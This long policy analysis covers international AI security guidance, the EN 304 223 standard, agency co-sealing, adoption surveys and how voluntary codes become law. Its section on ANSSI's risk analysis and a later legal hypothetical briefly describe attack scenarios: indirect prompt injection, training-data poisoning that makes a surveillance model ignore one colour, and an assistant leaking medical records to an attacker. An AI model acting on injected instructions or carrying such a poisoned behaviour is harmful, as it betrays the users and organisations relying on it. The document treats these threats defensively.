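The regulation has applied to all three European standards organisations since 9 July 2023. It matters most at ETSI, where companies can vote on some documents. The Commission may send requests only to organisations that comply. National bodies from outside the EU can still take part, but they must not block a standard that national bodies from the EU and the European Economic Area support.

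The Commission left ETSI out of the standards work for the AI Act, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. The British government had chosen ETSI partly because industry plays a key role in it.

The rule did not apply to EN 304 223, which the Commission had not requested. If the Commission asked ETSI for a version to support an EU law, companies could no longer vote on whether to accept the request or start the project.

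Companies could still write the draft and influence the national bodies. They make up more than half of the AI committees at the French, British and Dutch bodies. Only two of the British Standards Institution's 89 committee members come from civil society. The regulation therefore prevents companies from voting in their own name in the final vote, but does little to reduce the dependence on industry's knowledge during drafting.

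## How far countries coordinate

Agencies from 18 countries signed the 2023 guidelines. Agencies from only five wrote the May 2026 guidance on AI agents, but 14 countries joined a text on software components that July. Who signs depends largely on the subject and on which agency leads. The agencies agree on most technical advice, but their governments differ on whether companies should have to follow it. China has signed none of the main documents.

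### Who signed what

The next large group after 2023 formed around ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a risk analysis for the AI Action Summit in Paris. Seven countries then worked on CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers AI in places such as power stations and waterworks. In March 2026, seven countries joined Australia in reissuing Australian advice on AI supply chains, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence*.

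| Document | Date | Led by | Number of countries | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for secure AI development | Nov 2023 | UK, US | 18 | Five Eyes, Chile, Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore, South Korea |
| Papers on coding assistants and zero trust | 2024, Aug 2025 | France, Germany | 2 | France, Germany |
| Risk analysis for the Paris summit | Feb 2025 | France | 19 | Canada, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, India, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Singapore, Slovakia, Slovenia, South Korea, UK |
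| AI in industrial control systems | Dec 2025 | US, Australia | 7 | Five Eyes, Germany, Netherlands |
| AI supply chains | Mar 2026 | Australia | 8 | Five Eyes, Japan, Singapore, South Korea |
| AI agents | May 2026 | Probably Australia | 5 | Five Eyes |
| G7 list for AI SBOMs | May 2026 | Germany, Italy | 7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, UK, US, with the European Commission |
| SBOMs for all software | July 2026 | US | 14 | Australia, Canada, Czechia, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Poland, Slovakia, South Korea, US |

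Canada is the only country in every row except the Franco-German one.

There is some evidence that fewer countries now join in AI security guidance. No document specifically about AI has been backed by more than eight countries since February 2025, and the July 2026 text covers software in general. But the two AI documents with the most backers were also the most general, and both were linked to an international summit, where the host has good reason to collect signatures. The later ones deal with more specific subjects. Only another general document, open to every country that signed in 2023, would show whether the other countries have lost interest or were just not invited.

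The signatories also change from one document to the next. Ten countries signed both of the widely signed texts. Eight countries that signed in 2023, including the United States, Australia and Japan, did not sign ANSSI's analysis, and nine new countries did. ANSSI gave no reason for the American absence. The US and the UK both refused to sign the summit's political declaration, but the UK's NCSC signed ANSSI's analysis, so an agency's decision to sign can differ from its government's.

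#### How much depends on the United States

*Who Coordinates U.S. Cyber Defense?* (Canbaz, Otal and colleagues, 2025) covers a different kind of document, joint warnings about attacks. It maps the 41 agencies behind nine warnings issued from November 2024 to August 2025. CISA and the FBI had each worked with all 40 others, and the NSA and the Australian and British agencies had each worked with 38. The researchers warn that the coalition depends heavily on a few agencies and that a US retreat could weaken it.

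All nine warnings came from CISA's archive, which partly explains why American agencies rank highest. Canbaz and colleagues also counted every pair of signatories on a warning as a tie, so a warning with 20 signatories produces 190 ties, even if 15 of the signatories only added a logo.

Their concern is still reasonable, given CISA's staff losses. The French analysis shows that agencies can assemble a large group without the United States, at least for general advice. Warnings about current attacks are harder to replace because they depend on intelligence that smaller agencies may not have.

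### What co-sealing commits an agency to

Co-sealing a document places no legal duty on an agency, which can still give different advice at home. ANSSI and its partners added a disclaimer to their analysis, describing it as "only intended to contribute to discussions" and refusing liability for any damage from its use.

Agencies use different terms for their part in joint guidelines. The NCSC wrote that its partners would "endorse and co-seal" the 2023 guidelines. Japan's agency announced that it had signed them and published a provisional translation, according to SOFTIC, a Japanese software foundation. It is unclear from these terms how much each partner contributed.

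Australia's advice on AI supply chains best shows how agencies that add their logos to another country's guidance can also help revise it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) was a purely national text. Five months later, in a log of revisions titled *Co-seal changes* (2026), the agency credited the co-sealing agencies with helping to revise and expand the advice. MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) lists quarantine measures and tests of AI data among the main additions. A hospital that buys a set of X-ray images, for example, could keep it on an isolated computer and check for manipulated entries before training a model on it.

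Co-sealing can involve substantive editing. The NCSC published no log of edits for the 2023 guidelines, so it is unclear how much, if anything, Chile or Nigeria contributed beyond a logo.

### ANSSI's risk analysis

ANSSI presented its analysis on 7 February 2025. In its press release, *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), it credits 19 foreign agencies and five French institutions, including the data protection authority and the defence ministry's AI agency. ANSSI also consulted public and private organisations but did not name them.

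The analysis builds on the 2023 guidelines but is meant for users and policy-makers as well as developers. ANSSI and its partners describe five main scenarios:

- An attacker breaks into the ordinary IT that hosts an AI system.
- An attacker compromises a supplier, such as the maintainers of an open-source library.
- An attacker uses the AI system's connections to reach other systems, for instance through indirect prompt injection.
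- Employees rely on AI too much, or use AI tools without telling the IT department.
- An attacker poisons a training database, so the finished model gives wrong answers.

In its press release, ANSSI judged conventional attacks to be the most credible. It contrasted these with poisoning the training data of a warehouse's surveillance system so that the system ignores anyone wearing a certain colour. ANSSI considered this particularly complex because the attacker would have to prepare it long before the burglary.

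That argument applies to poisoning but not to prompt injection, which may require only an e-mail. The judgement was also made before AI agents spread through companies, so it may no longer hold.

ANSSI's point about investigations has held up better. After an ordinary break-in, specialists can look for stolen passwords or altered files, but if a model starts making odd decisions, they may never find out whether an attacker was responsible. ANSSI therefore wants organisations to design their systems to work without the AI component for a long time. For instance, a bank that suspected tampering with its fraud-detection model would need a simpler set of rules that it could use for weeks.

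Under the recommendations, organisations should match an AI system's autonomy to the risk and keep only the connections to other systems that its purpose requires. A list of questions covers suppliers' financial health and whether a contract allows the customer to switch back. Governments should build up testing and certification based on shared standards, and clarify how cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes divide the work.

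In their risk analysis, ANSSI and its partners did not rate how likely or damaging each scenario is, so a company cannot tell from it which scenario to spend money on first.

### AI in industrial control systems

Operational technology (OT) means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines. Mistakes in these systems can injure people, so the nine agencies behind the CISA principles address accidents as well as attacks. They warn that false alarms from an AI system can distract operators, and that operators who rely on AI may forget how to run a plant by hand.

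A waterworks that wanted a model to predict pump failures could apply the principles like this:

1. The control network sends sensor readings out to a separate computer. That computer has no standing connection back into the network.
2. The model predicts which pump is likely to fail.
3. An engineer decides whether to stop the pump.
4. If the predictions become too unreliable, the waterworks returns to its ordinary maintenance schedule.

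An attacker who took over the model could produce bad recommendations but could not open a valve. An approval rule protects an e-mail assistant in the same way.

The agencies note that existing AI standards mostly suit office IT, but they still recommend three ETSI documents, including TS 104 223 and the guide that began at Kainos. American agencies were therefore referring American infrastructure operators to a text that British officials had largely written. This is better evidence of coordination than the agencies' logos appearing together, because American and British engineers who follow the advice will work from the same provisions.

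The OT principles are less consistent with the later guidance on AI agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, although all six agencies behind that guidance also worked on the principles. The principles accept agents in critical infrastructure within limits, but five months later the six agencies advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. A waterworks that wanted an agent to schedule repairs could find support for the plan in the principles and a warning against it in the later guidance.

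### When a signatory's own advice differs

ANSSI gives stricter advice on its own than it does with partners. Its 2024 recommendations on generative AI tell organisations to rule out automated use of AI for critical actions on their IT systems. In the joint analysis, ANSSI and its partners ask organisations only to "limit" such use. ANSSI may have accepted the softer word to get 19 countries to agree, though it may also have changed its mind.

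On its web page *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, ANSSI supports new rules tailored to AI systems. The joint analysis recommends that policy-makers use existing regulations and adapt security requirements to the risk.

BSI differs mainly in emphasis. It signed the French analysis, which treats AI systems as software with some additional risks, but in its own publications it stresses how they differ from conventional IT.

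Joint guidance can be stricter than a participating country's own code, as it is for Britain on fail-safes. The CISA principles tell operators to keep fail-safes that return an AI-controlled process to ordinary automation or manual control. The NCSC worked on the principles and published them with its partners ten months after DSIT removed fail-safes from the British code.

### China, Singapore and the missing regions

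China's TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework covers many of the same attacks as the Western texts, including data poisoning and model theft. It also covers harmful content, ethics and effects on society. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the committee had less reason to separate the two than DSIT did.

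The framework is guidance, but TC260 has also written detailed requirements for public generative AI services, and regulators use them to review chatbots before launch. A 2024 TC260 document sets exact pass marks. An evaluator, for example, must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable. These marks mostly concern forbidden content, including political speech, so they would not help an auditor assess prompt injection. But they give companies clear thresholds, which EN 304 223 and BSI's catalogues lack.

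Singapore works with many other countries. It signed the 2023 guidelines, the French analysis and the Australian supply chain advice, and it also writes its own guidance. It published its *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* in October 2024, and the French analysis lists them among its references. The Singaporean guidelines divide an AI system's life into five stages, the last of which is end of life. Three months later, DSIT added a principle on end of life to the British code. In October 2025, Singapore's agency asked for comments on a draft addition about AI agents, more than six months before the Five Eyes published their guidance on agents.

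African and Latin American countries have played a much smaller role. The NCSC pointed to the "Global South" when it announced the 2023 guidelines, but Nigeria was the only African signatory and Chile the only Latin American one. Neither has signed any of the later documents in the table. India joined in 2025 and again in July 2026, so the later signatories are not all rich countries.

### Product law in Europe and voluntary advice in the United States

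European and American agencies sign many of the same texts but operate under different laws. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) noted in its voluntary list of elements for AI SBOMs that some countries' laws may already cover those elements.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include an ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) in a product's technical documentation, as CISA points out in its July 2026 guidance. Most of the act's duties apply from 11 December 2027, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

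The US government has mainly used its power as a customer. Morgan Lewis traces this policy to a 2021 executive order. The White House budget office then told federal agencies to obtain security declarations from software suppliers and, where appropriate, software bills of materials (SBOMs). In January 2026 the budget office withdrew those instructions and let each agency decide what to ask for.

Suppose a company makes a camera that uses AI to find faults in car parts, and sells it to factories in Ohio and Bavaria. It can protect both versions in the same way, and the joint guidance helps because engineers don't have to follow two sets of technical advice. The Ohio factory may not ask the company to prove anything, but for Bavaria the company has to assess the camera against the Cyber Resilience Act, write the documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and report vulnerabilities that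 attackers are exploiting.

If the European paperwork cost €200,000, it would add €200 per camera for a company that sold 1,000 in the EU, but only €4 for one that sold 50,000. The burden therefore falls mainly on small firms. The American approach also creates paperwork, since ten large customers may send ten different security questionnaires.

A company that already has an SBOM for Europe can give the same file to American customers at little extra cost. EU law may therefore spread some practices to the United States without an agreement between the two governments. But manufacturers still have to compare several technical documents on SBOMs, because BSI, Japan and India have each published their own.

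### Voting alongside China at ISO

China and the United States both vote at ISO, through the Standardization Administration of China and the American National Standards Institute. Each country has one vote, whatever its size. A draft normally fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it, so if 40 countries vote, at least 11 have to oppose it. Neither China nor the United States can therefore block a standard alone.

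A country that votes against an ISO draft must give technical reasons for its vote to count. But a cybersecurity agency that disagrees with another agency's text can decline to sign it without giving reasons, so outsiders learn nothing about the disagreement.

ISO/IEC 27090 shows that a committee that includes both countries can agree on a description of attacks on AI. This took about four years, although it was probably easier than agreeing on rules. Countries can explain data poisoning together without settling what a chatbot may say or who should punish a careless company.

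ISO also cannot replace the smaller groups when agencies need to exchange secrets. In a June statement on AI (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the heads of the Five Eyes agencies called their partnership "deep and transparent" and stressed that they share information about threats. They are unlikely to share that information with an ISO committee that includes China.

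## Whether organisations follow the guidance and when it binds them

Guidance endorsed by agencies from 18 countries may still not change what any company does. In Britain, most firms that sell AI security know the national code and the European standard based on it, EN 304 223, but there is no equivalent published figure for businesses that use AI. No law requires companies to follow the standard, though a customer can make it binding through a contract. Britain has already turned part of one voluntary security code into law.

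### How many organisations know the guidance

DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) has the best figures on ordinary businesses. The research company Ipsos surveyed 2,112 British businesses for it between August and December 2025. Ipsos asked roughly half of them where they had looked for cybersecurity advice in the past year, nearly always without suggesting answers. Of those asked, 27% named outside consultants or IT providers and 1% named the NCSC.

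Ipsos asked the other half whether they had heard of particular government schemes:

| Scheme | All businesses | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Aware, an advice campaign | 30% | 60% |
| Software Security Code of Practice | 22% | 51% |
| 10 Steps to Cyber Security | 17% | 49% |
| Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme | 17% | 64% |
| Cyber Governance Code of Practice | 16% | 51% |

DSIT gives no figure for awareness of the AI code. The two newest codes on the list, both from spring 2025, are probably the best guide to how many businesses would say they knew it. But businesses can overstate what they know. More of them claimed to know the Software Security Code, which was a few months old and meant for software suppliers, than Cyber Essentials, which dates from 2014. Some presumably said they knew the newer code because its name sounded plausible.

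DSIT also asked about AI directly and found that about 31% of businesses were using it, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices for AI, 38% planned to introduce some within a year and 31% had no such plans. Only about 7% of all businesses therefore had any security practices for AI.

DSIT didn't ask where those practices came from, and organisations may have adopted them independently of official guidance. About 24% of businesses, for example, had technical controls in all five areas covered by Cyber Essentials, but only 17% had heard of the scheme and 5% said they adhered to it.

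The two survey results don't show a trend, although the 24% with AI practices may look like a decline since early 2024, when 47% of respondents to an earlier survey had none. IFF Research's *Providing Government with Essential Data on Businesses’ AI Safeguards* (2025) explains that the earlier survey covered seven sectors, chosen because they were likely to use AI or because an attack on them could harm society. Two thirds of that survey's 350 respondents already used AI, compared with 21% in the later survey.

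#### Firms that sell AI security

Awareness is much higher among specialists. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) draws on interviews with 50 AI security providers between November 2025 and January 2026. 92% knew of the British AI code and 86% knew of the European standard. Before the interviewers mentioned either text, about half named the code or the standard among the guidelines they used to create or sell services.

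These figures warrant some caution. Fifty is a large share of the 111 such providers DSIT had identified in Britain, but firms that agree to answer a government survey may be unusually familiar with government publications. Providers also gain if customers want to comply. The survey opened on 26 November, 12 days before ETSI adopted the standard, so some respondents must have meant the earlier technical specification or the draft.

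Fewer providers used the texts than knew of them. When dealing with clients, 16% referred to the code and 14% to the standard, or seven or eight firms in each case. On a scale from 1 to 10, providers who knew the texts rated the expected influence on their products and services at 6.1 on average. Some of the firms that expected a strong influence said the code confirmed what they already did.

#### What nobody has measured

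International figures on adoption mostly concern documents other than the agencies' guidance. In *Managing Risks and Optimizing the Value of AI, GenAI and Agentic AI*, a report by the software company OpenText, 43% of respondents had a risk-based approach to governing AI. Of these, 72% used NIST's AI risk management framework, ISO's framework or both. That would be about 31% of all respondents, but this figure is approximate because the report's separate shares for NIST, ISO and both add up to 79% rather than 72%. Both frameworks also cover far more than security.

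No public survey appears to measure how many organisations follow the 2023 guidelines, BSI's catalogues, the G7 list or the Five Eyes advice on agents. BSI has no count of AIC4 audits either.

These texts are therefore de facto standards only in a narrow sense. Drafters at ETSI copied the British code, American agencies recommended the result, and about half of the British specialists in one survey used it in their work. There is no evidence that any of the texts has become the norm among businesses that merely use AI, and the figures for better-known schemes make it unlikely.

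### Contracts, audits and insurance

A customer can make a voluntary text binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract. Hall, who works for DSIT, recommends EN 304 223 for this purpose in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*. Hall suggests citing the standard in procurement and supplier requirements, and using it to produce evidence for audits.

Cyber Essentials shows that customers use official schemes this way. According to the breaches survey, the share of large businesses that require it of their suppliers rose from 10% to 26% in a year, though only 3% of all businesses do. One large property company had begun to require every new supplier to have Cyber Essentials Plus, which includes an outside technical check. A small IT firm was looking into certification "purely because clients are asking for it".

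Certification has spread at the same time. DSIT's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) covered 521 mostly medium-sized and large businesses in summer 2025, and 30% said they adhered to Cyber Essentials, up from 23% a year earlier. Customers' demands for certification are probably one of several reasons.

EN 304 223 would be harder to use in a contract. A supplier that promised to comply with the whole standard would be promising that its system was designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". After a successful prompt injection attack, the customer could argue that the supplier had broken the contract, and the standard contains no pass mark to settle the argument. A careful buyer would choose the provisions it can check and add its own tests for the rest.

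#### American government contracts

Governments can change their purchasing terms faster than they can pass laws. Will (2026) reported on 1 October 2026, in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, had issued AI terms that officials could use immediately, ahead of the formal rulemaking.

Congress has gone further on AI security in defence. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the Pentagon must weigh costs against benefits when it tailors the requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National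 Defense Authorization Act* describes a companion section that requires a policy for the Pentagon's own AI systems, which must address risks including data poisoning and jailbreaks.

Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains how section 1513 is supposed to reach companies:

1. The Pentagon develops the framework.
2. It adds the framework to its contract rules and to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its scheme for checking contractors' security.
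3. Contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon have to comply.

The law already requires the framework to be written, but contractors have nothing to comply with under section 1513 until the Pentagon completes the second step. CMMC is also in doubt. Its second phase was due to begin on 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it while a task force reviewed the scheme, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). In September, Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026) reported that officials were still working through contractors' comments.

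A company can ignore voluntary guidance, but it risks legal action if it promises the government to follow that guidance and then doesn't. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* notes that throughout 2025 the Justice Department reached settlements with companies that had accepted security requirements without investing enough in understanding and meeting them.

#### Auditors and insurers

Audits put a milder kind of pressure on companies. The consultancy usd reported in 2025 that audits of the type BSI describes in its finance catalogue were already under way. A bank that does badly in such an audit breaks no law, but its managers receive a written list of weaknesses and would find it hard to justify ignoring it if an attack followed.

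Insurers can influence security through the price of a policy. One charity told Ipsos that insurance would be "prohibitively expensive" without at least Cyber Essentials. Another had never found the scheme very useful but was considering Cyber Essentials Plus because insurers increasingly ask for it. It would be following the scheme mainly to save money, but doing so would still improve its security if the controls work.

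About 47% of British businesses have some insurance against cyber risks, so insurers could reach far more companies than the NCSC does. But there is no well-documented case of an insurer asking for EN 304 223 or another agency's AI guidance.

### What a court might consider reasonable

A company that harms someone through carelessness may have to pay damages, and a court has to decide how careful it should have been. Official guidance can influence that decision even if following it is voluntary.

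In 2015 an American appeals court considered whether the Federal Trade Commission could sue the hotel group Wyndham over three break-ins to its computers. Wyndham argued that it had not had fair notice of what security the law required. The court rejected this, partly because the commission had published a non-binding guide in 2007 that advised against many of the practices it now objected to. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether Wyndham's security had been inadequate.

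A company cannot always defend itself by showing that its competitors were equally careless. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tugs had none at the time, but the court still held the owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

Suppose a company's AI assistant sends customers' medical records to an attacker without needing anyone's approval. The customers' lawyer could show the court that six government agencies had recommended human approval for high-impact actions in May 2026. The company could reply that hardly anyone followed this advice, but under *The T. J. Hooper* that might not be enough. The company would have a better argument if approval had been impractical, for example because the assistant sent thousands of messages a day.

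Guidance is most useful to a court when it recommends something specific. A lawyer can easily prove that a company had no approval step, but would struggle to prove that its protections were not "proportionate". No court appears to have judged the security of an AI system by any of these texts.

### How a code for connected devices became law

The British government has already turned one voluntary security code into law. In October 2018 it published a code of practice, developed with the NCSC, for connected consumer devices such as cameras, toys and smart speakers. The first three of its 13 guidelines were that manufacturers should not use default passwords, should give people a way to report security flaws, and should keep software updated.

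ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in February 2019 and a European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. Many manufacturers still ignored the advice. In 2020 the IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, found that only about one in five had a public policy on reporting flaws, even though such a policy costs very little to introduce.

Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and the duties took effect on 29 April 2024. Ministers had set them out in regulations the year before:

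- A device's password must be unique to that device or chosen by the user.
- The manufacturer must publish information on how to report security flaws.
- The manufacturer must state the minimum period for which it will provide security updates.

A manufacturer can meet these duties by following the corresponding provisions of EN 303 645, which the regulations name. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

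The law covers only three of the code's 13 subjects, and it is weaker on updates. The code told manufacturers to provide updates, whereas the law only requires them to say how long they will do so, so a company that honestly announces a short period complies.

#### Comparison with the AI code

| Step | Connected devices | AI |
|---|---|---|
| British code | October 2018 | January 2025 |
| ETSI technical specification | February 2019 | April 2025 |
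| European standard | June 2020 | December 2025 |
| Act of Parliament | December 2022 | None |
| Duties in force | April 2024 | None |

The AI text became a European standard in about half the time the device text took. The device text then took another 46 months to become enforceable law. At the same pace, British companies would face legal duties based on the AI text from about October 2029.

There is no AI bill of this kind, and the government still treats its code as voluntary. However, Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes British policy as moving towards using standards, procurement and product regulation to improve security. In the survey of AI security providers, 51% said legislation would encourage them to expand their services, but 70% said client demand would.

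A law on AI would be harder to write than the device law because compliance would be harder to check. An inspector can buy three cameras and see whether they share a password, but cannot so easily test whether a chatbot withstands prompt injection. Parliament could start with duties that are as easy to check as the password rule. It could require developers to publish hashes of the model components they release, as EN 304 223 already does, and extend the device law's rule on reporting flaws to AI services. Neither duty would stop a prompt injection attack, but the second would help researchers report one.

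The device law also had a simpler target, since it regulates those who make, import or distribute a physical product. The AI code divides its duties between developers and system operators, and a developer abroad may provide the model over the internet and change it every week. Lawmakers would have to decide which of the two to fine.

The history of EN 303 645 also hints at the AI standard's prospects in EU law. When the EU introduced security requirements for connected radio equipment, CEN and CENELEC wrote a separate series, EN 18031. The Commission cited that series in January 2025 for the presumption of conformity, rather than EN 303 645. The AI standard, EN 304 223, is in a similar position, since the Commission is waiting for prEN 18282.

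### What EN 304 223 requires, and of whom

ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish the standard nationally and withdraw any conflicting ones. The deadline applied only to those bodies, so a German software company did not have to do anything by then. If DIN, the German standards body, had withdrawn a conflicting standard, the company could have kept using it unless a contract or law required otherwise.

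EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity with EU law. Under both the AI Act and Article 27 of the Cyber Resilience Act, only standards cited in the Official Journal give that presumption, according to *Harmonised standard*, a reference page on EU cybersecurity rules.

EN 304 223 does not meet the condition, because the Commission neither requested nor cited it. Harmonised standards normally have an annex that matches their clauses to the articles of a law. EN 304 223 has no such annex and lists the AI Act only as background reading.

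A company that has followed EN 304 223 for its recruitment software can say so in its technical documentation, but it must also explain why its measures satisfy Article 15 of the AI Act, and an inspector can reject that explanation.

This could change if the Commission requested a revised version from ETSI and cited the result, or if lawmakers referred to the standard directly, as Britain did with EN 303 645. BSI and the Federal Network Agency could also borrow from it when they write their joint specifications for inspectors under the German KI-MIG. German inspectors might then test for parts of the standard, even though following it would give companies no presumption of conformity.

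### Agents on sale since the May 2026 advice

The Five Eyes agencies' advice to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks has had little visible effect on what companies sell. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that can act without waiting for a request and can browse the web, send e-mail and make purchases through accounts the user connects. It has since opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

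Meta has a competing agent, Muse. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that people in the United States and Canada set up more than 10 million Muse accounts in a month and a half. They did so within months of the agencies' warning, though not all of them will have given the agent access to their e-mail or money, and some may have tried it only once.

An agent with access to a person's mailbox and payment details is not doing low-risk, non-sensitive work, even if the person approves each purchase. Access to the mailbox alone is often enough to reset the passwords for that person's other accounts.

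The companies are not breaking a rule, because the guidance is voluntary and the agencies wrote it for organisations rather than private individuals. The launches therefore show that the advice did not hold back the consumer market, but they do not show whether banks or hospitals have followed it. Nobody seems to have published a survey of whether they have.

The limited evidence on protective measures is discouraging. TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds* describes a survey by Check Point, a company that sells security products. Only 17% of organisations had broadly introduced controls such as filtering outputs and authorising an AI system's use of tools, and 56% had no formal process for testing the security of their generative AI applications or tested it only occasionally. Check Point benefits from such findings, but they are consistent with DSIT's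 figure of 24% with any AI security practices.

Employees can also bring consumer agents into an organisation without anyone deciding to buy them. If a purchasing manager connects her own agent to her work account, the agent can read the company's contracts, and the security staff may not know. The company can prevent this with an ordinary IT setting that lets only approved applications connect to its mail system. This works whether or not the agent's developer follows the guidance.
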